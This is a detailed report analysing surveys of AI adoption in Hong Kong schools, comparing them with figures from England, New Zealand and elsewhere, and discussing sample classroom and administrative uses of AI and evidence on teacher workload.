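The schools were also answering the Education Bureau, which funds and inspects them and had been encouraging them to use AI. A school might not want to appear behind. The bureau told legislators that it reviewed how well schools were using AI through inspections, visits and its regular survey on digital education. A head who knew this might have rounded 40 per cent of teachers up to half.

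The overall picture would change only if many schools had exaggerated their use of AI. If one in ten of the schools below the halfway mark claimed to be above it, and no school made the opposite mistake, the true share would be about 58 per cent instead of 62. The true share would fall below half only if about a quarter of those schools had overstated their use.

Some schools also had a reason to understate their use of AI, because the bureau had told them that their answers would help it decide what support to offer. However, they are unlikely to have tailored their answers to the AI grant. According to *Govt launches $500m AI scheme* (2025), the bureau sent schools the details on 16 December, four days after the survey closed. Schools already knew from the Chief Executive's annual policy speech that money was coming, but not exactly what they would have to do to get it.

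The bureau could test the survey answers against what its own staff see in schools. In *LCQ6*, the government's July 2026 reply to a legislator, the Secretary for Education said the bureau would verify schools' self-evaluations and review digital education through visits and focus groups. The bureau does not appear to have published any comparison between what its staff see and the 2025 survey. Even a small comparison would help. For example, inspectors could ask every teacher at 50 randomly chosen schools how often they used AI, then compare the results with what each school had reported.

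### Earlier surveys and a possible repeat

The bureau has surveyed schools about information technology since the 2015/16 school year, but these surveys contain no earlier figure to compare with the 62 per cent. Its March 2024 questionnaire did not mention AI, although ChatGPT had been released more than a year before. In it, the bureau asked schools how many tablets, notebooks and smartphones they owned, whether students could bring their own devices, and how the schools taught students to judge and use information responsibly.

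Most of that questionnaire consisted of 17 statements that schools could agree or disagree with, all describing improvements in learning and teaching, such as more motivated students or more confident teachers. Statements like these tend to produce favourable answers, because many people find it easier to agree than to disagree. The bureau may have written the AI questionnaire differently, but this is another reason to want to see it.

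The Education Bureau renamed the survey series with its *Survey on Digital Education for the 2024/25 school year* (2025), which ran from 25 April to 9 May 2025. That July, the bureau told legislators that schools generally agreed that digital technology could help students learn, but this does not show how many schools were using AI.

The survey of late 2025 therefore appears to be the bureau's first to focus on AI. Its title refers to the 2025/26 school year, which suggests that the bureau may have intended to repeat it, but the bureau does not appear to have announced a second round by early December 2026.

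Some of the results would be hard to compare with a later survey because the rules have changed. In *Holistic Planning of School-based Digital Education and Related Teacher Training* (2026), a circular sent in August, the Education Bureau requires schools to include digital education, including AI, in their plans for 2026/27 and tells school leaders to set up a task force. If the share of schools with AI in their plans rose from 45 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, this would mainly show that schools had followed instructions. The question about teachers' use would be a better guide to change, since no rule requires half of a school's teachers to use AI. The bureau could make that question more informative by asking how many teachers use AI every week.

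## The Our Hong Kong Foundation survey of teachers and students

The Education Bureau relied on schools to estimate how many of their teachers used AI. Our Hong Kong Foundation, a local think tank, asked teachers and students directly, and more than nine in ten of each group said they used it. Even if the true shares were much lower, it is hard to believe that 40 per cent of the city's schools were not using AI a few months later.

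### Who took part

The foundation ran its survey from July to December 2025, using questionnaires and interviews. It collected about 1,200 responses, including 833 from students and 313 from teachers. The remaining 54 or so presumably came from principals. The survey aimed to understand how teachers and students used AI tools and what they needed, according to Our Hong Kong Foundation's slides on the results, *人工智能(AI)在中小學教育的應用與發展* (2026). The results cover which tools people used, what they used them for, what worried them, and how skilled they thought they were.

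About 90 per cent of the participating schools were secondary schools, compared with 44 per cent of all schools in the city. The Education Bureau found that secondary teachers were more likely to use AI than primary teachers, so the foundation's mix of schools probably raised its figure for teachers. For example, if 93 per cent of secondary teachers and 75 per cent of primary teachers used AI, a sample that was 90 per cent secondary would give 91 per cent, while an equal mix would give 84 per cent.

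If the 313 teachers were a random sample, the margin of error around 91 per cent would be about 3 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because teachers at the same school influence one another and schools that agree to take part in a survey on AI are probably more interested in the subject than most.

### What they used AI for

The main results for the two groups were as follows.

| Result | Teachers | Students |
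|---|---|---|
| Used AI tools | Over 91% | Over 95% |
| Most common purpose | Teaching support (57%) | Searching for information (35%) |
| Second most common purpose | Administrative tasks (26%) | Homework and projects (29%) |
| Worried about privacy or disclosure of data | 54% | 37% |
| Average rating of own AI skill, from 1 to 10 | 5 | 6.5 |

RTHK reported that most teachers and students relied on AI tools daily, but the percentages in its report are for any use of AI, so they could include people who used a chatbot only twice in a term.

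The figures on why teachers and students used AI are easy to misread. The Standard presented the 57 per cent as a share of the teachers who used AI, which would be about 52 per cent of all teachers. Yet *Hong Kong’s AI education blueprint is a start* (Kwok, 2026), by the foundation's deputy research director, reports from the same survey that two-thirds of teachers said they integrated AI tools in their classrooms, a higher figure for a narrower activity. Both figures can be right if each teacher named one main purpose. A teacher who used AI mostly for paperwork but sometimes in lessons would then count towards the two-thirds but not the 57 per cent. In that case, many more than 26 per cent of teachers might have used AI for some administrative work, and many more than 29 per cent of students for some homework.

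If every teacher who brought AI into class also counted as a user, about a quarter of all teachers used it only outside lessons. Kwok said the share who used it in class varied by subject, from about 89 per cent for information and communication technology to 70 per cent for languages and science, 44 per cent for mathematics, and 40 per cent for visual arts, music and history. With 313 teachers divided among so many subjects, some of these groups must have been small. If 30 of them taught mathematics, the margin of error around 44 per cent would be about 18 points, so the difference between mathematics and history could easily be due to chance. The difference between technology and history is probably real.

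Kwok also described the question in two ways, as teaching students to use AI tools and as integrating AI into teaching. A mathematics teacher who used a chatbot to write exercises but never showed students how to use one might answer yes only to the second.

Poe, a service that gives access to many companies' chatbots, was the most popular tool among teachers, and 87 per cent used it. Students most often used the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek and Doubao. The survey was therefore largely about generative AI, as was the Education University's, so the two are easier to compare.

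Nearly all the teachers used AI, but most worried about its effect on students. The Standard reported that 71 per cent worried that over-reliance would undermine students' problem-solving and 63 per cent that it would affect their critical thinking. Only 3 per cent thought AI had no negative effects. Kwok said many teachers now avoided setting written homework because they feared students would secretly use AI to write it.

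These are opinions about harm, and the foundation took its evidence of actual harm from studies abroad. The closest evidence in its own survey is that 23 per cent of students said they would find it difficult to finish their homework without AI, while 39 per cent felt confident of managing alone. Some of that 23 per cent may have found homework difficult before chatbots existed. To separate them from the rest, researchers would need to know how the same students coped earlier, or watch them work without AI now.

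### Why the self-ratings do not show who is more skilled

The Standard concluded from the ratings of 5 and 6.5 that teachers were struggling to keep pace with their students. The foundation cited the ratings as evidence that teachers lacked the ability and knowledge to guide students properly. The ratings alone do not establish either conclusion, because nobody tested what either group could do.

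People have to decide for themselves what a 5 or an 8 means, usually by comparing themselves with someone. Students may compare themselves with their classmates or parents, and teachers with the colleague who runs the computer room or with what they would need to know to teach a good lesson about AI. A teacher and a student with the same skill could therefore give themselves different marks.

Teachers and students also do different things with AI. A student who gets a passable essay out of a chatbot has done what the task required and might reasonably claim an 8. A teacher may be just as good at getting the essay but also has to spot invented quotations, judge whether the exercise helped a weak writer, and keep pupils' names out of the prompt. Knowing about these problems may lead teachers to rate themselves lower, while students who are unaware of them may rate themselves too highly. In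 the same survey, 16 per cent of students admitted to entering personal information into AI tools, and others may have done so without noticing.

Researchers could easily test whether teachers or students are more skilled by giving both groups the same chatbot-written passage with ten planted errors and counting how many each person found. They could then check whether people who rated themselves highly found more errors than the rest.

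The ratings are better evidence about confidence. The lawmaker Michael Ngai Ming-tak told a Legislative Council panel that the teachers' score reflected a lack of confidence, according to The Standard's *Teachers need confidence through AI practice says education chief*. Low confidence matters because teachers who feel unsure may avoid AI in class regardless of their ability. A later survey of 437 teachers and parents asked about confidence directly. Parents were apparently unsure too, rating their confidence in teaching children to use AI at 2.98 out of 5, as Wen Wei Po (香港文匯報) reported in *學生用AI學習 家長憂慮大於期望 最擔心誘發抄襲* (2026).

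### How 91 per cent of teachers and 60 per cent of schools can both be right

The foundation counted teachers and students, while the 60 per cent Cheung reported from the Education University survey is a share of schools. The two figures would still contradict each other if the remaining 40 per cent of schools had no AI.

If 91 per cent of the teachers at every school used AI, a school with 50 teachers would have about 45 users, and one with 10 teachers would have nine. Real schools differ more than this, but not many could have no users, because all the teachers at such a school must belong to the 9 per cent who don't use AI. If all schools had the same number of teachers, at most 9 per cent of schools could have no users.

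Differences in school size do not explain much of the gap either. For 40 per cent of schools to employ only 9 per cent of teachers, those schools would have to average about 11 teachers each and the rest about 76, assuming an overall average of 50. Special schools are small, but they make up only about 5 per cent of the city's schools.

The argument holds even if the 91 per cent is somewhat too high. If schools were of equal size and 40 per cent of them had no teachers using AI, at most 60 per cent of teachers could be using it, and only if every teacher at the other schools did. The foundation's figure would then be more than 30 points too high. Its sample leaned towards secondary schools and probably towards keen ones, but an error of that size is unlikely. The foundation also finished its survey about five months before the Education University started collecting answers, and the share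 of teachers using AI probably rose in between.

Almost all of the schools said to be delaying must therefore have had teachers who used AI. This is further evidence, separate from the Education Bureau's figures on school plans, that the 60 per cent is closer to a count of schools that had adopted AI as organisations.

The foundation's two-thirds figure for classroom use also fits the bureau's results better than its 91 per cent figure does, because those results implied that at most about 85 per cent of secondary teachers were using AI for learning and teaching.

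An invented group of ten schools, each with 50 teachers, shows how all these results could hold at once.

| | Six schools that have organised their use of AI | Four schools that have not | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who use AI for anything | 288 of 300 (96%) | 168 of 200 (84%) | 456 of 500 (91%) |
| Teachers who use AI in class | 240 of 300 (80%) | 92 of 200 (46%) | 332 of 500 (66%) |
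| Schools where at least half the teachers use AI in class | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 10 (60%) |

At the four schools in the middle column, 42 of the 50 teachers use AI, yet a principal there could truthfully say that the school is putting off AI. The example simplifies reality, where the schools with the most users are not always the ones with plans.

### The same gap in other organisations

On 2 June 2026 the Hong Kong Internet Registration Corporation, which oversees the city's internet domain names, announced a survey of 800 organisations. HKFP's *Over 90% of Hong Kong organisations use AI tools* (2026) reported that these were companies, schools and non-governmental organisations, and that 94 per cent had used AI tools. Of those, 63 per cent had no internal policy on using AI and 68 per cent had run no AI training. Employees at almost half of the organisations had used tools their employer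 had not authorised.

The result depends heavily on what counts as using AI, as it does for schools. About 94 per cent of the organisations had used it, about 35 per cent had used it and written a policy (37 per cent of the 94 per cent), and about 30 per cent had used it and trained at least one person.

These figures are weak evidence about schools in particular, because HKFP reported all the organisations together. Only about 48 of the 800 had not used AI. If the survey covered a few dozen schools, the total would barely change even if half of them had not used AI. Schools may also do better than other organisations on training, because they can send teachers to government-funded courses.

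### The foundation's case for common frameworks

The foundation thought it risky to leave so much use of AI to individual teachers and students. In January 2026 it asked the government for two frameworks. One would cover how teachers should bring AI into lessons, and when and how students may use it. The other would be an AI literacy curriculum that builds up from lower primary. At the time, the city's AI curriculum covered only junior secondary, and the coding lessons for upper primary taught algorithmic thinking but did not cover AI directly.

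The foundation also argued that teachers and students mostly relied on international tools that were not designed for schools and gave children too little protection, and that Hong Kong had no guidelines on the risks of AI in education. It called these tools "open-sourced", which is wrong for Poe, Copilot and Gemini, but the error does not affect its concern about children.

Our Hong Kong Foundation pointed to Singapore, Finland and the OECD as models. Teachers could use its examples from the OECD's framework almost unchanged. In one, primary pupils compare their own work with poems written by AI and discuss what makes something original. In another, secondary students look at how particular artists' styles appear in AI-generated pictures, then debate whether such use needs the artist's consent.

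Kwok told RTHK that very binding frameworks were "practically impossible", and that examples like these would give teachers something to follow. He is being realistic, since no Education Bureau rule can stop a student from using a free chatbot at home. A looser framework would help teachers who already use AI decide what to allow, but a school short of staff would still have to find someone to put the guidance into practice. Kwok accepted that publishing a framework would achieve nothing without follow-up. The foundation wanted AI training for trainee teachers and for teachers of every subject, whereas existing courses concentrated on science. But training seems to explain only part of the difference between subjects, since the foundation's survey found that language teachers used AI in class as often as science teachers did. Chatbots produce text, which probably makes them easier to use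 in an English lesson than in a music lesson.

The Education Bureau has since published documents that match both requests. In June 2026 it issued the Blueprint with two supplements, an AI literacy framework and a guide to using AI in teaching. The foundation can't take all the credit, because the bureau was already preparing a framework in January. In July, Kwok still thought schools needed more than the Blueprint provided.

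The foundation also wanted one citywide platform for AI learning resources, on the existing Hong Kong Education City website. It argued that schools choosing AI tools separately pay several times over for similar products and scatter students' data across many companies' systems. A survey of teachers and students is weak evidence for this, as few of them would know what other schools buy. The Hong Kong Future Economy Institute, another think tank, published better evidence on the data in August 2026. In *香港中小學 AI應用與數據治理*, 何, 趙 and 王 (2026) drew on a year of visits to more than 80 schools and over 200,000 anonymised pieces of students' AI work. They found that schools commonly ran several AI platforms with no shared data format, so teachers could not follow a student's progress from one to another. According to The Standard's *Think tank calls for AI data governance* (2026), some schools used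 more than a dozen platforms, and very few had any way to track whether the tools worked.

A single platform would make buying simpler, but it would also put far more children's records at risk in one breach and leave schools with less choice. 何 and colleagues argued that Hong Kong lacked a system for accumulating learning data and moving it safely between platforms. Common data standards could provide much of that while letting schools keep the tools they prefer, though schools would still pay separately for similar products.

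## Surveys of AI use in schools elsewhere

Kong Siu-cheung, who led the Education University survey, reportedly considers Hong Kong's use of AI in schools strong by world standards. Surveys from England and New Zealand suggest that Hong Kong's teachers use AI at least as much as teachers there. It is much harder to say whether Hong Kong's schools are ahead as organisations, because researchers in each place have asked schools different questions.

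### What Kong may have meant

The claim that the adoption rate is "strong, by global standards" comes from a photo caption in Cheung's article that paraphrases Kong. The caption names no country, survey or year, and doesn't specify which adoption rate he meant, though it was probably the 60 per cent of schools in the headline.

"Global standards" could mean the world as a whole or other wealthy school systems. Almost any rich city would compare well with the world as a whole, since many schools lack reliable internet access. A comparison with other wealthy systems is a harder test, and more useful to a government deciding whether its schools need help. A fair comparison would also need figures that count the same thing at about the same time.

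### Two surveys of England's schools

England's Department for Education pays IFF Research, an independent agency, to survey schools about technology every two years. The agency's *Technology in Schools survey* (2025) collected answers between January and May 2025 from 1,211 teachers, 795 school leaders and 489 heads of information technology (IT) at 1,634 state primary and secondary schools, excluding special schools. The agency picked the teachers from the government's workforce census and asked their schools to forward the invitations. This should have brought in fewer enthusiasts than an open invitation, although teachers could still ignore the email.

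The agency asked how often teachers used generative AI for lesson planning, administration, written feedback, live lessons and marking. It found that 44 per cent used it at least "sometimes" for one or more of these tasks. Lesson planning was the most common, at 35 per cent, and marking the least, at 5 per cent. Another 19 per cent used AI "rarely" for lesson planning, and counting them as users would raise the overall figure to at least 54 per cent.

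The heads of IT answered for their schools, and 41 per cent said their school had invested in at least one AI-related tool since January 2023. This measure is fairly easy to meet, because the most common purchase, at 34 per cent of schools, was a better licence for software such as Google Classroom or Microsoft Education, which now includes AI tools. Only 10 per cent had bought licences for general tools such as ChatGPT. Among school leaders, 49 per cent said their school completely barred students from using generative AI in lessons, so a school could have paid for AI and still kept it from its students.

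The second, more recent survey is the National Education Union's *State of education*, which questioned union members online from 5 to 16 February 2026. The 9,408 teachers in English state schools who answered about AI could choose several tasks they used it for, or "none of the above". About 76 per cent chose at least one task, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. The most common was creating resources, at 61 per cent.

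The union weighted the results to match the personal and professional characteristics of the teaching workforce, but weighting cannot correct for self-selection. The direction of any bias is unclear, because many of the comments the union published came from teachers who disliked AI, and they may have been as keen to reply as teachers who used it.

The union's 53 per cent for 2025 is close to the official survey's figure, which is at least 54 per cent if "rarely" counts as use. The two surveys used very different methods, so this agreement makes both more believable. It also suggests that most of the difference between 44 and 76 per cent comes from a year of rapid growth, and much of the rest from what counts as "use".

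### New Zealand's "unplanned" schools

For *Ready or not* (2026), the Education Review Office (ERO), the government agency that evaluates New Zealand's schools, studied English-medium state and state-integrated schools with students in Year 5 and above. In the first school term of 2026, it collected survey answers from 859 teachers and 472 school leaders and visited eight schools. It found that 88 per cent of primary teachers, 82 per cent of secondary teachers and 93 per cent of leaders used AI in their work. Like the English union, ERO counted any use, however occasional.

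New Zealand's primary teachers were slightly ahead of its secondary teachers in using AI, whereas primary teachers were behind in Hong Kong and in England's official survey. New Zealand's primary teachers told ERO that AI helped them plan for several subjects and year levels at once, and they were more likely than secondary teachers to use it for reports to parents. Since primary schools don't lag everywhere, Hong Kong's gap may be partly due to local causes, such as its AI funding for junior secondary science.

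ERO classed about three in four schools as "unplanned" in their approach to AI and the rest as "planned/strategic". Many schools had no guidance for teachers or students, and the guidance that existed was not always useful. "Unplanned" is a broad judgement of how a school manages AI and does not measure how much its staff use it.

Answers to single questions are easier to compare with results elsewhere. Only 28 per cent of leaders said their school had a policy on how teachers could use AI in teaching, and another 41 per cent said their school was writing one. Large schools were more than twice as likely as small ones to have a policy (34 per cent against 15 per cent). Small schools have fewer people to spare for writing policies, a problem similar to the manpower shortage that Hong Kong's delaying schools reported.

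### Figures from China, Japan and the OECD

A resource centre of mainland China's education ministry published a report on teachers and generative AI in May 2026. According to CCTV.com's *人工智能时代教师的“育人”价值更加珍贵* (2026), 92.3 per cent of teachers were inclined to bring AI into their classroom teaching. This figure measures willingness rather than use, so it is not directly comparable with Hong Kong's 91 per cent, though the two are close. The 81 per cent who said AI saved them preparation time are better evidence of use, unless the centre asked only teachers who already used AI.

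Japan's education ministry (MEXT) used the method closest to the Education Bureau's. For its *GIGAスクール構想の下での校務DXチェックリスト* (2026), it asked public primary and lower secondary schools to assess themselves in November and December 2025, and 28,049 of them (98.6 per cent) replied. The dates and response rate are almost the same as in Hong Kong, but the checklist is about digital tools in school administration, so it is little help in judging the Education Bureau's figures on teaching.

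Japan's earlier results are also too old to compare with Hong Kong's 60 per cent. In December 2023, more than two years before the Hong Kong survey, ReseEd (2023) reported that about 25 per cent of Japan's public primary and lower secondary schools used generative AI for administrative work.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. Its *Student school life and beyond* covers students' use of AI chatbots in the 2025 round. ETUCE's *PISA 2025*, from the European teachers' unions, reports that 45.5 per cent of students used AI for learning at least weekly. In Hong Kong, 230 secondary schools and 6,445 students took part, according to HKU's *Factsheet about Hong Kong’s Participation in PISA 2025*. PISA is good for comparing students because every country follows the same procedures, but a high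 figure for Hong Kong's students would not confirm Kong's claim about its schools.

### How Hong Kong compares

The table groups the main English and New Zealand results by what the researchers counted.

| What was counted | Survey | Date | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | IFF Research, England | January–May 2025 | Generative AI at least sometimes for any of five tasks | 44% |
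| Teachers | National Education Union, England | February 2026 | Any use of AI tools for work | 76% |
| Teachers | ERO, New Zealand | First term of 2026 | Any use of AI for work | 88% primary, 82% secondary |
| Leaders | ERO, New Zealand | First term of 2026 | Any use of AI for work | 93% |
| Schools, according to heads of IT | IFF Research, England | January–May 2025 | Invested in an AI-related tool since January 2023 | 41% |
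| Schools, according to heads of IT | IFF Research, England | January–May 2025 | Policy on safe and appropriate use of generative AI | 22% |
| Schools, according to leaders | ERO, New Zealand | First term of 2026 | Policy on teachers' use of AI in teaching | 28% |

Teachers are the easiest group to compare. Our Hong Kong Foundation found that over 91 per cent of teachers used AI in the second half of 2025, and most of its participating schools were secondary. The closest foreign figure is 82 per cent, for secondary teachers in New Zealand. If Hong Kong's true share were also 82 per cent, the foundation would have got 91 per cent had AI users been about 2.2 times as likely as other teachers to take part. That is quite possible in a voluntary survey about AI, so Hong Kong and New Zealand may well be level.

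Hong Kong's lead over England is probably real. If Hong Kong's true share were 76 per cent, the same as the English union's figure, AI users would have had to be about 3.2 times as likely as non-users to take part in the survey to produce 91 per cent. The foundation also finished its survey before the union began its own, while use in England was still rising, so the difference in timing should have narrowed the gap. Comparing the 91 per cent with England's official 44 per cent would greatly exaggerate the lead. Of that 47-point difference, about 9 points separate the official figure from the union's for 2025, 23 come from growth over the following year, and the remaining 15 are Hong Kong's lead over the union's later figure.

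Schools are harder to compare. The Education Bureau found that at least half the teachers had started using AI for learning and teaching in 54.2 per cent of primary schools and 70.2 per cent of secondary schools. Neither the English nor the New Zealand researchers published a matching figure, but the share of teachers who use AI sets a lower limit on it. If schools have equal numbers of teachers, the limit is twice the share of teachers minus 100 per cent. For example, if 88 per cent of teachers use AI, then at least 76 per cent of schools must have half or more of their teachers using it. The minimum occurs when every teacher at those schools uses AI and just under half do at the rest (76 + half of 24 = 88).

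| Teachers | Share using AI | Lowest possible share of schools where at least half use it |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, primary | 88% | 76% |
| New Zealand, secondary | 82% | 64% |
| England, all | 76% | 52% |

The comparison can't show whether Hong Kong's or New Zealand's primary schools are ahead, though it gives no reason to think that Hong Kong's are. Hong Kong's would be well behind on these numbers, but the New Zealand figures include teachers who used AI only for emails and other administrative work, which the Education Bureau's question left out. ERO found that 79 per cent of the teachers who used AI made teaching resources with it. If only those teachers counted, and the percentage was the same in primary schools, about 70 per cent of primary teachers would qualify and the minimum would fall to about 39 per cent, below Hong Kong's figure.

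The best evidence for Kong comes from schools' investment in AI and staff training. About 70 per cent or more of Hong Kong's publicly funded schools had used Quality Education Fund money or resources to bring AI into teaching, while 41 per cent of English schools had invested in an AI-related tool. In close to half of Hong Kong's schools, all teaching staff had taken part in AI training. In England, only 21 per cent of primary schools and 25 per cent of secondary schools offered any training in generative AI. The highest training figure IFF Research gives is 36 per cent, for secondary academies (state schools outside local council control).

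Part of this lead may be due to timing, since the English answers are six to eleven months older. Another 46 per cent of England's primary schools and 53 per cent of its secondary schools planned to offer training. If even half of them had done so by the end of 2025, close to half of all English schools would have been offering it. Money may explain some of the rest, since Hong Kong's schools could draw on a public fund for AI, while 95 per cent of English school leaders said budgets held back their use of technology.

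Kong's claim cannot be tested as it stands, because none of these foreign surveys sorted schools into those exploring AI, those that had begun to use it and those delaying. He is very likely right if he meant only that AI is common in Hong Kong's schools compared with the rest of the world, but there is little evidence that they lead other wealthy systems. The main evidence is that Hong Kong was ahead of England in early 2025, while New Zealand's teachers appear to use AI about as much as Hong Kong's.

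### Use without plans

In Hong Kong, many teachers used AI at schools that had not yet put it in their plans, and the same happened in England and New Zealand. In England, 76 per cent of the union's teachers used AI and 49 per cent reported that their school had no AI policy for staff or students. These two groups must overlap, so at least 25 per cent used AI at a school where they knew of no policy. In New Zealand, 93 per cent of leaders used AI themselves but only 28 per cent had a school policy on teachers' use of it in teaching, so at least 65 per cent were using AI before their school had finished such a policy.

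The English union describes its 49 per cent as "half of schools", although it is a share of teachers. The same kind of conversion makes Hong Kong's 60 per cent hard to interpret. A secondary school usually has more teachers than a primary school and is more likely to have a policy, so the share of schools without one could be higher than 49 per cent. It could also be lower, because some teachers may not have known about their school's policy. Even among the heads of IT in the official survey, 23 per cent didn't know whether their school had one.

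The size of the gap depends heavily on which document researchers ask about. *New study claims just 2% of schools in England have AI strategies* (Hale, 2026) reported a figure far below the 22 per cent of schools with a policy on generative AI. A strategy usually sets out what a school wants to achieve, while a policy tells people what they may and may not do. The Education Bureau asked instead whether AI was in the school's plan, and about 45 per cent of schools said it was. A single paragraph in an annual plan might be enough for a school to say yes, so the 45 per cent doesn't show that Hong Kong's schools plan better than England's.

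The gap between teachers' use of AI and school policies for students may be widening in England. Teachers' use rose by 23 percentage points in a year, while the share who said their school had no AI policy specifically for students stayed at 66 per cent. In interviews for the official survey, schools without a policy typically said that too few people used AI to justify one, that they were still exploring, or that their leaders discouraged AI. The first reason probably no longer applies at many schools.

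New Zealand's experience suggests that schools write rules on AI quickly when they have to. Its qualifications authority requires secondary schools to include AI in their assessment policies. As a result, 77 per cent had rules on students' use of AI in assessments, another 21 per cent were writing them, and no leader said their school had none. Primary schools have no such requirement, and 22 per cent of them had rules. Advice alone seems to have had much less effect, since 53 per cent of leaders and 73 per cent of teachers had not looked at the education ministry's guidance on AI.

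Secondary students in New Zealand told the Education Review Office (ERO) that teachers at the same school, and even in the same subject, applied different rules on AI. Hong Kong's schools now have to include AI in their plans, and most will presumably comply, but teachers within a school could still apply different rules.

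## What Hong Kong schools do with AI and what is known of the results

Schools in Hong Kong use AI to set exercises, prepare lessons, coach runners and draft documents. There is much less evidence that any of this works. The best evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from England. The main Hong Kong study of pupils' results compared frequent users of a mathematics platform with pupils who rarely used it, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to the platform.

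### Examples from schools

At Methodist College, mathematics teachers use the Lambda Math platform before, during and after lessons. According to The Standard's *Building Hong Kongs Digital Classroom for the AI Age*, students preview a lesson by answering AI-generated questions, explore abstract ideas through moving diagrams, and get feedback after each quiz. Teachers tell them to think first, then use AI to compare and evaluate answers. Methodist School, a primary school, uses AI in Chinese writing and science to guide pupils who need support and challenge the others. At Po Leung Kuk Chee Jing Yin Primary School, Robocoach software uses a phone camera to count pupils' running laps and monitor their posture. The article is largely promotional and gives no results for any of the three schools.

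Ho Lap College, a secondary school, gave six demonstration lessons with AI tools on 22 May 2026, in subjects from mathematics to visual arts. Its announcement, *AI Open Lesson Research (Phase 3)* (2026), described its teachers as "beginning to integrate" AI into their lessons, although this was the third phase of the project. The Education University was collecting its questionnaires at about the same time. A teacher at a school like this could reasonably have answered either that the school was "actively exploring" AI or that it had begun to use AI but was still learning.

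Some schools teach students how AI works but may not use it in other lessons. *Cultivating AI innovation on campus* (2026) describes a three-month after-class course on identifying fish that Kowloon True Light School ran in 2025. Students first dissected fish and prepared specimens, then used the programming language Python and the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to train a program to recognise fish in pictures.

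### Making a fractions quiz

In June 2026 the Education Bureau published *在学习领域/科目应用人工智能的学与教举隅*, a collection of sample lessons showing how teachers of each subject might use AI. In one lesson, Primary 4 pupils, aged about nine, practise simplifying fractions, such as reducing 12/18 to 2/3.

The teacher asks an AI tool for a web page that gives pupils ten random fractions to simplify within a time limit and responds as soon as they submit their answers. The teacher can also ask for hints and for questions that get harder or easier depending on how the pupil is doing. The tool returns a working page, so the teacher doesn't need to know how to program. Pupils use the page after class, and it counts their right and wrong answers. The teacher then collects the results, goes over the difficult points in class and adjusts the exercise.

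The bureau tells teachers to check that the content fits the curriculum and that the questions, hints and pictures match the way the class normally learns the topic. Teachers would also be wise to try the page as a pupil would, including some deliberately wrong answers, because a page can look fine and still mark badly. For example, if a pupil reduces 12/18 to 6/9 and stops, a program that checks only the value will accept the answer because the fractions are equal, even though the lesson is meant to teach pupils to go on to 2/3.

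Choosing fractions at random can also produce questions with nothing to simplify. There are 190 fractions smaller than 1 with a denominator from 2 to 20, counting equal ones such as 1/2 and 2/4 separately, and 127 of them are already in their simplest form. If the program picked from all 190 at random, about two-thirds of its questions would have this problem. The teacher could fix this by telling the tool to start with a simple fraction and multiply the top and bottom by the same number.

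Even when the page works, a teacher can learn little from the count of right and wrong answers about why a pupil is struggling. The page marks both 6/9 and 6/18 wrong as simplifications of 12/18, but the pupil who wrote 6/9 understands the method and stopped too early, while the one who wrote 6/18 divided only the top number and may not understand what a fraction is. The teacher would need the page to save each pupil's answers, or would have to ask the pupils in class how they worked them out. Pupils may also have had help at home from a parent or a chatbot, which is another reason to follow up in class, as the bureau recommends.

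In other sample lessons, the bureau limits what the tool may do. Senior chemistry students draw the shapes of molecules and upload them, and the teacher sets the tool to point out types of error without giving the correct drawing. In computing, a teacher can use AI to trace how a student's program runs and suggest corrections, but the bureau warns against using this analysis as the final mark. It notes that AI may not test enough boundary cases, values at the edge of what a program should accept. For example, if a ticket program gives a discount to children aged 6 to 12, testing it with an 8-year-old will not reveal that it wrongly charges a 12-year-old full price.

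These lessons are advice on how to use AI, and the bureau does not report how many schools have tried them or whether pupils learned more as a result.

### Turning a meeting into minutes

Public accounts of administrative use contain much less detail. The Education University of Hong Kong says its focus groups produced case studies of AI in administrative work, but its announcement describes none of them. The following example is invented. It combines turning speech into text and drafting documents, two uses that the Education Bureau mentions in the Blueprint.

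Eight teachers meet for 40 minutes to plan a parents' evening. With everyone's agreement, one of them records it on a phone and uploads the recording to a transcription tool, which returns several thousand characters of text. The teacher pastes the text into a chatbot and asks for minutes in the school's usual format, listing each decision, the person responsible and the deadline, and leaving blank anything the teachers didn't settle. The chatbot returns a one-page draft within seconds.

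Someone who attended the meeting then has to check the draft. Names need particular care because many Chinese characters sound the same and the tool may choose the wrong ones. The chatbot may also record a suggestion as a decision. If one teacher proposes 14 November, another objects and the conversation moves on, the draft might list 14 November as the agreed date. If nobody notices, the office could send that date to several hundred families.

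Omissions are harder to spot than mistakes. A reader may notice a wrong date, but nothing on the page shows that the chatbot has left out a promise to find an interpreter. One person could write down the decisions during the meeting and compare this short list with the draft. That would be quicker than listening to the whole recording again, which would take 40 minutes and might use up all the time saved.

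The recording may also contain private information, such as a pupil's illness or a family's divorce. 何 and colleagues found in their study for the Hong Kong Future Economy Institute that some schools already replace pupils' names with codes before sending material to an outside AI model. This works for written text, but a recording captures names as people say them, before anyone can replace them. The school would have to pause the recording during such discussions or use transcription software that runs on its own computers.

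### Whether AI saves teachers time

Teachers in the Education University survey expected AI to reduce the time they spend on administrative work. British teachers' experience suggests that AI can make the job feel lighter without shortening the working week. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 British teachers for Bett, an education technology trade show. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, reports that about 80 per cent of them used AI regularly, double the share a year earlier. Among those who used it, 51 per cent said it had reduced their workload, but only 35 per cent worked fewer hours as a result, while 55 per cent worked the same hours and 4 per cent worked more.

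Some accounts present these figures as shares of all teachers. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, writes that half of teachers reported a lower workload and a third shorter hours. If the percentages cover only teachers who use AI, as Illingworth says, the shares of all teachers are about 41 and 28 per cent. Kenney also reports that one in ten said AI had increased their workload.

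At least 16 per cent of the users (51 minus 35) must have felt that their workload had fallen without working fewer hours. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reports that teachers used the time they saved for other work. That may still be worthwhile, for example if a teacher saves half an hour on worksheets and uses it to help a pupil who has fallen behind. But teachers may not feel that AI has lived up to its promise, and Tes' *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (2026) reports that their enthusiasm was fading rapidly even as more of them used it.

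Bett brings together companies that sell technology to schools, so it has a commercial interest in AI. This is a reason for some caution about the 80 per cent, but less about the result on hours, which does little to promote AI. A bigger weakness is that teachers had to judge for themselves what AI had changed, and few people know how long a task would have taken them without it.

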